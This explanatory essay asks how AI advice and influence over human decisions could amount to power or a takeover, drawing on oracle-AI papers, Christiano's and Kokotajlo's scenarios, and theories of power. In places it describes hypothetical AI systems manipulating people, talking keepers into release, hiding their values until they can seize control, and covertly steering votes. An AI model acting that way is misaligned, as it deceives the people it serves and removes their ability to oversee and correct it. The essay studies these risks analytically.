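# Can AI gain power by influencing human decisions? How such influence is defined and measured

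## How does AI enter human decisions, and why might that give it power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence human decisions mostly by answering questions. A person asks which laptop to buy or how to word a resignation letter, reads the reply and acts on it. An AI's influence is the difference its output makes to what a person believes, wants or does, compared with what would have happened without that output. Much of this influence is small and welcome, but since the early 2010s researchers in AI safety, a field concerned with how advanced AI could cause serious harm, have asked whether it could grow into control. In the extreme case, which these researchers call a takeover, AI systems would gain decisive control over what happens without seizing anything, while people still formally approved every decision.

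### Assistants and agents

Most of this advice comes from large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text by predicting piece by piece what should come next. A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a model of this kind to reply to what the user types, and nothing else need change until the user does something. An AI agent connects the model to tools so it can open web pages, send messages or pay for things, and it works through many steps towards a goal without new instructions at each one. OpenAI launched a personal agent called a dot in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, while the user sets the goals and decides what it may do on its own.

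Developers also train these models on human approval. They show people several answers to the same question, ask which is best, and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. This makes the models far more useful, but it also rewards anything else that wins approval, and people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them or sounds confident. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasted persuading someone with helping them figure out what is true. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure, and persuasion is easy to measure because developers can check whether the person agrees. It may take years to learn whether the person ended up closer to the truth, and sometimes no one will find out.

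### One decision, from search to signature

Suppose a manager at a food company needs a new supplier of cardboard boxes. This ordinary case shows where an AI can influence a decision.

She first asks an assistant which firms in her region make food-grade boxes. Forty do, but the assistant lists only twelve. The other twenty-eight have lost the contract without anyone rejecting them. More people now search this way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, and that an advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. Advertising gives sellers a commercial interest in the place where buyers look for options.

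Next she asks for the three firms that best fit her needs. "Needs" is vague, so someone has to decide whether a poor delivery record rules a firm out or only counts against it. In principle that decision is hers, but the AI may make it without her ever learning that there was a decision to make.

The assistant then compares the three suppliers, and it can influence her choice here without saying anything false. It can describe the same supplier as late 5% of the time or on time 95% of the time. It can also give a price difference per box, which makes it look trivial, or per year, which makes it look serious.

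She reads a recommendation only now, and most people would say this is when the AI influenced her. This is also when its influence is easiest to resist, because she can see the advice and argue against it.

She asks for a memo to the finance director. If the assistant writes it from scratch, the reasons it chooses also reach the director, who may not know that an AI was involved. This kind of drafting seems to be less common than editing. In a study of ChatGPT use summarised by Harvard's D3 research institute, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those were requests to edit, criticise or summarise existing text.

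An agent can also take the final step of placing the order. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday tasks such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, which is a household version of the manager's problem, and starting a refund request once the user approves. Software can also make routine choices without a person. A Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), lists a "Decisions API", which lets another program have a model pick from preset options in a fraction of a second. A company could use such a service to handle its reordering without anyone reading a recommendation.

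Requiring a manager's approval for each order helps prevent unwanted purchases, but it protects her less against influence, because she is still approving one of three firms shortlisted from forty. That influence should be judged against what she would have done without the AI. If she would have phoned only the two suppliers she already knew, a list of twelve widened her choice, and the AI's influence left her better able to get what she wanted. Trade directories, search engines and human assistants have long shaped decisions in the same way, but one system can now handle every step from the search to the order.

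### How much people use it

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had already adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. They used an automated classifier on a representative sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, so most of the advice concerns private life. They also concluded that ChatGPT's economic value comes through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs.

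The same study sorted messages by what the user wanted. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% were "asking" messages, which seek information or advice, 40% were "doing" messages, which request a finished piece of work, and 11% were "expressing" messages, which share feelings or engage in role play. Taken with the daily total in that title, these shares imply about 1.2 billion requests for information or advice every day in mid-2025. Many of those requests, such as one for the boiling point of sugar syrup, involve no decision. A person who asks for advice but then does what they had already planned also counts as a user, even though the advice didn't influence them.

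Agents reach far fewer people so far. OpenAI says Codex and ChatGPT Work, two of its agent products, have more than 35 million weekly users (新浪网, *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿*, 2026). That is about 3% of the company's total. The gap may narrow, since OpenAI extended dots to a cheaper subscription on 2 December 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). For now, though, AI affects the world mainly through people who read its answers and then act themselves.

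### Persuasion, manipulation, deference and dependence

An answer can change what someone does in quite different ways, and the differences matter for whether anybody should worry.

Rational persuasion offers reasons that a person can check. For example, an AI assistant tells a manager that the cheapest box supplier missed one in eight deliveries last year. She confirms this in the records and changes her mind. Manipulation can also change her mind, but it would work just as well if the reasons were bad. For example, the assistant falsely hints that a rival is about to take the supplier's last free capacity, and she signs in a hurry.

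Deference means adopting an AI's recommendation in place of one's own judgment, and it requires no change of mind. For example, a manager who has no particular view about which boxes to buy accepts the AI's recommendation. Dependence builds up over many decisions, until a person or institution would find it very hard to do without the AI. In the manager's case, after two years nobody in her office remembers how to compare bids, and relearning it would take months.

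Persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. Definitions of persuasion and deception differ between authors and often depend on intention and belief. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that these concepts do not apply straightforwardly to language models. It is usually more practical to examine whether the output left readers with true beliefs and reasons they could test.

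Deference can be sensible. People defer to pilots and pharmacists, and a manager who defers to an assistant with better judgment than her own will make better decisions. But a good record also makes people stop checking. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops questioning them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals never changed, and no one deceived them. OpenAI has observed something similar in its customers, though it presents this as good news. "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply," the company wrote in a post quoted by CTV News. Deeper use could mean well-earned trust or growing dependence, and usage figures alone don't show which.

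### Where the worry came from

The idea that an AI's advice might be dangerous began with a proposal to make AI safe by restricting it to giving advice. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the proposal in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an "oracle" as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) compared oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. Oracles seem benign by comparison. Armstrong judged them strictly safer than AIs that can act freely, but warned that people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or might simply become dependent on the oracle, which could happen without any hostile plan.

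Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. They modelled the worst case, in which an oracle would earn its highest possible reward by escaping and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. They then looked for incentives that would make such an answer worthless to the oracle.

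One design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may only choose from a short list of answers already believed to be safe. The other, the counterfactual oracle, can write at length but earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Every so often, at random, the system hides the answer from people and sends it to an automatic judge, which waits for events to unfold and scores it. In symbols the reward is

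$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts, and $I_E$ equals 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people see it. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because whenever there is a reader to manipulate, the reward is zero.

A small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows why this matters even for an oracle with no wish to escape. They trained a simple network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to the forecast. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the figure forecast. If a firm would have earned 6 and the oracle announces 6, the firm earns 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people reacted to it. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, because the firm would then earn 4.2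 plus 6.3. Training an oracle to make accurate published forecasts would therefore push it towards announcing 10.5. The firm would then earn 75% more than it would have without a forecast, though no reader would have believed anything false. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that on questions of this type the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

The oracle papers considered one very capable machine and its keepers, whereas Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a whole society that uses AI in its companies, police forces and legislatures and slowly loses control. In the first half of the post, Christiano argued that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be reached by trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep what works, but trial and error is not enough to help Bob work out whether he should vote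 for her, because no quick measurement shows success. Institutions therefore drift towards what they can measure, such as reported crime instead of crime, or investors who feel that they have made a difference because their advisers have arranged for them to feel it. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, and conceded that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying.

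The post's second half concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training could select such systems by accident, because performing well on the training objective is a good way to gain influence, and they would therefore score as well as systems that simply pursue the intended goal. Early on, they would gain influence by being useful, for instance by making reasonable policy recommendations so that people consult them more widely. Later, once society could no longer recover from many systems failing together, they would stop cooperating. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking behaviour would arise by default, but said he did not know how often. A commenter under the post complained that a Vox article had taken "influence" to mean skill at swaying people, when the argument concerns anything that tends to increase its own power and numbers, by persuasion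 or by force.

A year later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo turned to persuasion itself. In the subtitle of *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo asked whether there could be "AI takeover without AGI or agency" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of human mental abilities). The tools included news feeds, chatbots with millions of daily users, and "coaches" that tell a human speaker what to say next. Kokotajlo worried mainly that movements would use such tools on their own members to make them more faithful, and that ideologies would become harder to leave and better at spreading. Society would then be worse at noticing its problems, including dangerous AI. In the post, which is openly speculative, Kokotajlo predicts gradual progress, improving defences and a modest overall decline in how well societies reason, and gives only a 5% chance that the issue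 matters more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Readers asked how this could be a takeover, since tools without goals do not try to take over anything. Kokotajlo agreed that the subtitle had been a mistake but defended the idea by comparing two cases. In the first, an AI with its own goals persuades people to conquer the world for it. The soldiers, planners and engineers are all human, yet it seems fair to call this an AI takeover. In the second, people use a persuasion tool on themselves until they are fanatically committed to whatever it was set to promote. The two worlds look nearly the same from outside. Another commenter replied that the second case is hardly about AI, because some values have always spread better than others. For this commenter, the important question is whether people become more persuasive faster than they become better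 at everything else that shapes the future. The objection has force, because it means that researchers would have to show that AI changes who, or what, makes decisions, as well as showing that it is persuasive.

These arguments were made before a billion people consulted AI every week, and with almost no data on how people respond to its advice. They leave open whether such influence is power or only help that people are free to refuse, and whether anyone can measure it.

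## When does influence over people amount to power over them?

People influence one another constantly, and nobody would call most of it power. A radio presenter who mentions rain, for example, changes what thousands of listeners wear to work. Theorists have never agreed on what separates power from ordinary influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, many of them regard power as an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people will always argue over its proper use, though some dispute this. The disagreement matters for AI because an assistant that threatens nobody has a great deal of power under some definitions and none under others.

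### The difference a recommendation makes

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to ...". He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but Dahl has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn left when it would normally go straight on does have power.

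Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. If $w$ is something A might do and $x$ is something B might do in response, the amount of A's power is

$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w),$$

the probability that B does $x$ when A does $w$, minus the probability that B does $x$ when A does not. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98.

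Suppose a town council approves 70% of building plans when its AI adviser recommends them and 40% when the adviser makes no recommendation. The AI's $M$ is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. If $M$ were 1, the council would approve every plan the AI recommended and no others. If it were zero, the recommendation would make no difference. $M$ is negative when a request makes the requested action less likely, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the son reliably goes swimming because he was asked. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and $M$ measures influence directly.

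The council's figures could mislead. Suppose councillors approve 70% of popular plans and 40% of unpopular ones, and the AI recommends only the popular ones, but the councillors ignore it. The approval rates would still be 70% with a recommendation and 40% without one, but the AI's true $M$ would be zero. Dahl ran into a similar problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate. A senator who had no position of his own and always guessed how the majority would vote would have ranked at the top, even though the Senate would have had power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Assistants trained on human approval are likely chameleons, so frequent agreement between people and their AI is weak evidence of influence. Researchers need to see what people do with comparable plans when the AI makes no recommendation.

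A reliable $M$ still measures influence over only one kind of response from one group of people. Dahl could get each of ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from parking too long. He saw no way to tell whether he or the police had more power, because no common scale combines the number of people, the range of things they will do and the change in probability. An AI that moves a council by 30 points on park benches has the same $M$ as one that moves it by 30 points on where to build a hospital.

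### Plans that never reach a vote

Dahl's measure also requires a decision to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1963) argued that studying only decisions misses half of power. They called the other half "nondecision-making", which limits actual decisions to "safe" issues. One example came from a study of a small town where school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that the town held to rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote. A researcher reading the minutes would have found no conflict.

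An AI adviser could keep an issue from reaching a council vote without recommending anything. Suppose it sorts residents' letters into items for the next meeting and files every complaint about flooding in one street under routine maintenance. No flood plan comes to a vote, so approval rates don't measure the AI's influence. Control over which options reach the people who decide, known as agenda control, can therefore matter more than recommendations. Researchers can still find the grievance, as Bachrach and Baratz replied to critics who said nobody can observe a non-event. In the council's case, researchers could compare the letters with the agenda.

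Bachrach and Baratz would nevertheless have denied that this adviser had power. They used the word only when B gives way because A threatens to take away something B values, and an adviser that can only recommend cannot make such a threat. If councillors follow the AI because its advice seems reasonable by their own values, Bachrach and Baratz would say it has authority. The AI doesn't have to state its reasons, so long as it could. If the councillors wrongly believe that good reasons support the advice, the authority is "false". They would find it hard to tell whether a language model's authority is false, because the model can write a fluent justification for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one.

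Their vocabulary helps separate obedience out of fear from agreement, but it defines power too narrowly for AI. Even if nobody frightens a council, it may build in the wrong place because it relied on a false authority, and it has then done something it would not otherwise have done.

### Advice that changes what people want

The social theorist Steven Lukes argues in *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005) that Bachrach and Baratz improved on Dahl but still looked for power only where they could find a conflict or a grievance. People may have no grievance because someone has shaped what they want. Lukes considers it the supreme exercise of power to get people "to have the desires you want them to have", and says this takes ordinary forms, such as control of information and the way children grow up.

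Dahl's measure can fail badly here, as the council's road plans show. Before the councillors had an AI, they approved 40% of plans to widen roads. Their AI always discusses such plans in terms of journey times. Three years later, the councillors have come to think that a good town is one people can drive through quickly, and they approve 70% of the plans whether or not the AI recommends them. $M$ is now 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, although the AI has changed the council more deeply than any single recommendation could. To detect the 30-point effect that $M$ misses, a researcher would have to compare the council with a similar one that never used the AI.

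The councillors may simply have learned something. They may never have thought about how long people spend in traffic, and may be right to care about it now. Lukes separated domination from learning by appealing to people's "real interests", which they may not recognise. The political scientist Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, objected that this lets an analyst accuse people of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst. Lukes admitted that such language can sound patronising, but maintained that evidence can support or refute claims about real interests. If an AI changed the councillors' view of a good town, one could at least tell them how it had changed, show them what the AI had left out, and see whether they still held the new view.

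In the first edition, Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. He later came to think this was wrong, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on the first of those points. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order, but most people would still say that the slave is unfree. In Pettit's view, this is because the master could interfere at any time without having to answer to the slave's interests. Pettit calls this domination, and it exists even if the master never interferes. Philosophers call this view of freedom republican, after an old tradition of political thought unrelated to the American party.

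Suppose the council's AI has given excellent advice for ten years, and the councillors can no longer judge a plan without it. The company that runs it could change its recommendations with an overnight update, but has never done so. Dahl's measure might show that the AI improved many decisions, whereas Pettit would ask what the councillors could do if the advice began to harm their interests. The company would have little power over them if they could notice the change and switch to another adviser within a week, but considerable power if switching would take years. The sociologist Richard Emerson took this idea further by equating one party's power over another with the other's dependence on it.

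*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies republican theory to digital advertising and social media algorithms and argues that AI already threatens people's freedom from unaccountable power. Other work applies the theory to the far future and concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people less free, because it could treat them however it liked.

The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees with Pettit. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck argues that domination need not reduce freedom if the dominating agent is of the right kind, meaning that it aims "to give us as much freedom as possible" but can still interfere for the right reasons. Luck does not claim that such a world would be good, only that any fault in it would not be a loss of freedom. This argument works if people can be sure of the agent's character and that character never changes. Neither condition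 holds for a commercial assistant whose developer updates it every few months, so Pettit's view is more convincing for present systems.

### Power over and power to

So far, power has meant power over other people. But someone who learns to swim also gains a power, without anyone else having to give anything up. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) uses this difference to examine an argument that many people find obvious, that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it.

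Power over someone, as Dahl described it, is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, while "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power over people need not take anything from them. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players do many things they would not otherwise do, but they have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and further their careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore reserves the term "domination", one of the three forms of human disempowerment he discusses, for illegitimate power over someone. Domination always has a loser because it requires someone to be dominated.

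One person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing any. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, and the patients can also do more because they are well.

The obvious argument confuses these two kinds of power. It relies on the unstated premise that one party's gain is always another's loss, which is true of domination. But the usual reason to expect AI systems to gain power is that money, computers and technology help with almost any goal, so an AI system that pursues goals might try to acquire them. That is a reason to expect AI to gain power *to* do things, which does not by itself leave humans with less power, so the conclusion does not follow.

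Humans may still lose power, and Bales suggests that a better argument for this could show that AI systems will dominate people, or that the way these systems acquire or use power to do things will leave people with less of it. A new mining technique can increase the supply of metal for everyone, but when easily mined metal is scarce, whatever one party takes is unavailable to others. An AI adviser that handles all of a council's planning work gains power to do things, and at first the council does too, because it gets through more plans. If the council then closes its planning department to save money, it can no longer draft a plan by itself. It has lost power through its own decision, without the AI taking anything from it. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire power on a large scale, though he guesses that they won't seek it insatiably.

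Much depends on what makes power over someone illegitimate. Allen discusses two views of when power over people dominates them. On the first, it does so unless its holder uses it for their benefit. On the second, it does so unless they actually benefit. Suppose that an assistant recommends a box supplier to a manager because the supplier paid for the placement, and that the supplier also happens to be the best one. The manager benefits, but the company behind the assistant did not act for her benefit, so only the first view counts this as domination. Bales thinks that cases like this do involve domination, and that people should weigh this harm against what they gain. Bales's view seems right for advice in particular, since the manager would have received the same recommendation if the supplier had been the third best.

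### Does power need an intention?

Many classic definitions of power require intent. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, defined power as the chance of people to realise their own will "even against the resistance of others". Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects.

The best argument for this view is that many things change what people do without having power over them. A river that floods every spring can drive many families from their homes, but it has no power over them in any political sense, because it doesn't intend to make them leave. If the families built a wall, a person who wanted them gone might try something else, which a river can't do. Weber's phrase about resistance refers to this ability to keep getting one's way when others push back. People also use the word "power" to identify who could have acted differently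 and should answer for the result, and a river can't be held responsible in this way.

If that is correct, most of the power in AI advice belongs to humans. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) says that people mostly still set the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go. The paper also treats agency as a matter of degree, built from capacities such as representing the world, having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. A motion-sensitive light has almost none of these capacities, a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little, and newer AI agents have much more. So there may be no exact point at which an AI's influence starts to express its own will.

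Those who think a consistent effect is enough can point out that intention makes no difference to the people affected. Dahl stated that $M$ is independent of A's intent. Bachrach and Baratz, quoted by Lukes, held that someone who creates barriers to public debate has power whether they do so "consciously or unconsciously". Lukes went further and argued that institutions can keep issues out of politics even when no individual chose or intended that result. An AI might lean towards new roads whenever the case for and against them is close, and that lean may be an accident of training. If a thousand councils follow it, the roads get built just as they would if somebody had planned it. Researchers can also measure the effect now, whereas to prove intention they would first have to agree on what an intention is in a machine.

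An AI influences what happens if it has an effect, but having an effect doesn't mean being able to get one's way. In Dahl's example of a father and son, the father's requests have a large and reliable effect, yet the lawn stays uncut. Intention also helps to predict what will happen when people resist. If councillors discover that their AI is biased towards roads, they can allow for the bias, and most of the AI's influence disappears. An AI that was actually trying to get roads built would change its approach once the old one stopped working. Until the councillors correct for it, even an unintended bias is useful to anyone who finds out about it. A road builder who learns that the AI favours plans with a section on journey times will add one, and then has power over the council and intends to use it to get roads built.

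### Does following good advice cost people power?

Suppose a council wants to protect its town from floods and must choose between drainage schemes 100 times. On its own, it chooses the scheme that best serves its aims 60 times. If it always adopts the AI's recommendation, 30 of its choices change, 25 for the better and 5 for the worse, so it chooses the best scheme 80 times. The AI has influenced the council, but the council is also better able to achieve its aims, and in Bales's terms the council's power to protect the town has grown.

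This is a strong case that deference can empower people. People who trust a pharmacist do not lose control of their health, and they would have less control if they insisted on working out every dose themselves. AI advice also reaches people who could never have paid for an expert. A village council with no engineer gives up very little judgment about drainage when it defers to an AI, because it had little to begin with, and it may gain a defence against contractors who know much more than it does. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, the councillors have recognised the advice as reasonable by their own values, which is different from submitting to someone.

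The opposing argument is that having a power includes being able to do otherwise and to tell when one should. Oberman's driver still gets everywhere on time with the directions, but can now do less without them. The councillors can tell that their 80 choices were good only if someone can judge a drainage scheme independently. If they have also let the AI teach them what counts as a good scheme, they may keep approving its advice after it has stopped serving their original aims. This is Lukes's worry, and it would apply even if nobody meant to mislead them.

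The example of the honourable coach helps to decide between these. The players follow instructions and become better at basketball, so they could take their skills to another team. They can also see for themselves whether they are winning. Some advice works in the same way, for instance when an AI explains why a scheme would fail and the councillors spot the same fault in the next one. Other advice leads to a good decision but leaves the councillors no better at making one. Relying on it can still be sensible, as it is with the pharmacist, because licensing and other pharmacists provide a check that the patient cannot.

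Without any check, the council could be slow to discover that deferring to the AI no longer helped. Suppose the AI still corrects 25 of the council's choices but begins to spoil 15 instead of 5. The council would choose well 70 times out of 100, still better than it did alone, so deferring would remain the right policy. At 25 spoiled choices it would gain nothing from the AI, and beyond that it would do worse than it did alone. A council that still employed an engineer, or sometimes sent the same scheme to a second adviser, would have a chance of noticing.

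## How much influence would count as a takeover?

Someone on an internet forum described an imaginary world and asked whether an AI had taken it over. In this world, 25% of people want more public money for proposal A and 75% want it for proposal B. The AI favours A, and A gets the money. The AI's preferred option wins every choice of this kind, however many people want something else. The AI also ensures that a vocal minority always supports the winning side. It runs on so many simple programs that nobody could identify one that was in charge, and almost everyone dismisses people who suspect an AI as crackpots.

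One reply was that a takeover means total control. By this definition, an AI that could turn all the world's factories over to making paperclips has taken over, even if it never does so, but one that could only win a subsidy for paperclips has not. Another reply was that control is a matter of degree, and depends on how much the state of a thing varies with an agent's decisions. Healthy people control their arms almost completely, because their arms go up when they decide to raise them and stay down when they don't. Prisoners and seriously ill people have less control over their bodies, and this definition doesn't require specifying the point at which they would have none.

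### Total control

Writing about AI takeover often refers to total control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI systems may prefer a world "where they are fully in control" and may wholly disempower the people trying to control them. A contributor to the forum discussion *What do you imagine, when you imagine “taking over the world”?* described what absolute control would require. The AI would have to be able to veto anyone's deliberate actions, at any scale. It would also have to be able to take any action open to any person or group, and using this ability could never weaken it.

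No human ruler has come close to meeting the strictest standard for a takeover. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that Napoleon could appoint his brother king of a country but might not have been able to stop him from making a bad decision. An emperor who ruled the whole world with Napoleon's powers would not have taken it over by that standard.

It is unclear whether the 25/75 world counts as a takeover under the total definition, because the story doesn't specify whether the AI needs a minority that already wants A or can create a minority in favour of anything. If it needs an existing minority, it can only choose among things that some people want, and it could never turn all the factories over to paperclips. If it can create one, perhaps it could. The majority loses every budget decision in both cases, so a definition that requires an answer about paperclips first is too demanding.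 The definition is right, though, to cover what the AI could do as well as what it has done, as Pettit's account of domination does.

### Control by degrees

The graded definition works better for the example. If the AI had favoured B, B would have won, so the result depends entirely on the AI's preference.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures of 25% and 75%. Even without AI, small groups that care a lot about an issue sometimes beat large groups that care a little. Suppose such minorities would have won 30 of 100 budget decisions anyway. In that case, the AI changed only 70 results, even though the majority lost all 100. If the minorities would have won every time, the AI might have changed nothing, like Dahl's chameleon.

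Whether influence counts as a takeover also depends on whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is always relative to someone and to some level of decision. In the 25/75 world, a family still decides where to live and what to eat, but the electorate no longer decides how to spend its taxes. The supporters of A get everything they ask for, but they aren't in control either, because they would start losing if the AI's preference changed.

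Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court may be unable to do its job, which is serious, but calling this a takeover would be odd because nothing has gained the control that the court lost.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales divides human disempowerment into three forms. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good daily lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it can be partial.

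Each of these can happen without the others. A rich AI could employ people and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Bales would call this domination if the AI did it purely for its own ends, but the workers might live comfortably. An AI that took most of the world's farmland could leave people unable to feed themselves without telling anyone what to do. Bales also imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would then have no say in most of what happened, though he leaves somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for people who live so well.

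On these terms, the people of the 25/75 world have lost their say over public spending. The AI probably dominates them too, since it doesn't have to answer to the interests of the majority. None of this requires anyone to be incapacitated. Proposal A might even give the town better schools than B would have, so the takeover might not show up as falling living standards.

Bales argues that the most radical disempowerment requires extremely strong AI power, and he starts from the AI's goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no reason to run civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might treat even slight human interference as a threat.

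Whether an AI would take control of people also depends on its abilities. A weak system couldn't gain power over people, and a very strong one would have little reason to, because it could do the work itself and would have nothing to fear from them. The motive to control people is strongest in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and Bales is not sure that such a zone exists. An AI above that zone could still ruin people by taking their resources, but only if it wanted nearly unlimited resources and force worked better than trade. Humans would probably retaliate against force, with help from any AI systems they still controlled, so an AI might do better by paying for what it wanted.

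Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Experiments have since added some evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control and seek power, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They could not be confident that the results of any of the studies would carry over to everyday use.

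The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it describes an earlier generation of AI. It also excludes what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the AI or feel pressure from competitors. A "weakly plausible" verdict on power-seeking is therefore almost no evidence about whether an AI adviser could end up in control.

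### Taking over part of the way

An AI might also get what it wants by changing what people want, and it could do this openly. Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, pointed out that people's superficial tastes change a lot, for example from opera to rock and roll. An AI with unusual values could take advantage of this. In Grace's example, the AI wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could put the design on a flag or make it an emoji. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could speak as though everyone already liked stripes, or hint that elites did.

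Many accounts of takeover assume that an AI with strange values would hide them until it could seize everything. Grace thinks it might do better to take a smaller share. Taking over 1% of the world might give it about 1% of the future on average, since it could later lose that share or increase it. Suppose that hiding gives the AI a one in a thousand chance of controlling the whole future. It would then get 0.1% of the future on average, about a tenth of what it might get by taking over 1% of the world.

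Openly settling for a small share of influence seems a worse option for an AI if its developers are watching. An AI that promotes stripes reveals its unusual values, and its developers can retrain or replace it. Over time, this could leave only systems that have no such values and systems that hide them well. People also routinely gain small shares of influence, for example by earning a salary and buying a house, and nobody would call that a takeover.

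Grace argues that a partial shift in values need not be bad. For example, people who enjoy sending each other striped emojis lose nothing if an AI enjoys it too. A commenter on the post replied that this depends on how much the AI wants. An AI might be satisfied with some stripes, or it might want people to spend all their time making them.

In the 25/75 story, the AI's control is obvious because the results go against what most people want, but partial value change could remove that mismatch. Suppose the AI openly persuades 30 of every 75 supporters of B to change sides. Proposal A then wins a fair vote by 55% to 45%. The result matches public opinion, yet B would have won without the AI. Bales says that shaping preferences like this would not be disenfranchisement, although it raises similar issues. Whether anyone should object depends on how the AI persuaded people. If it gave them true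 reasons that they could check, they may have made a better choice. The size of the influence is the same whichever method the AI used, so it makes sense to measure it first and judge the method separately.

### Six dimensions

How far an AI has gone towards a takeover depends on several factors that can vary separately: the share of decisions it affects, their stakes, the size of its effect on each one, whether its effects push in a common direction, whether people can contest them, and whether people can reverse them. Three cases show how these factors combine: a route planner, a single AI model that advises most of a country's ministries, and the 25/75 world.

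| | Route planner | One model advising most ministries | The 25/75 world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Most journeys its users make | Most major government decisions | Every disputed spending decision |
| Stakes | A few minutes per trip | Hospitals, taxes, policing | Whole public budgets |
| Size of effect | Large, since drivers usually follow it | Moderate, say 10 percentage points | Complete |
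| Common direction | Towards faster roads | The same leanings in every ministry | Whatever the AI favours |
| Ability to contest | Drivers can ignore it | Good if ministers have their own experts | Almost none in practice |
| Reversibility | The same day | Months or years if the experts have left | None until somebody finds the AI |

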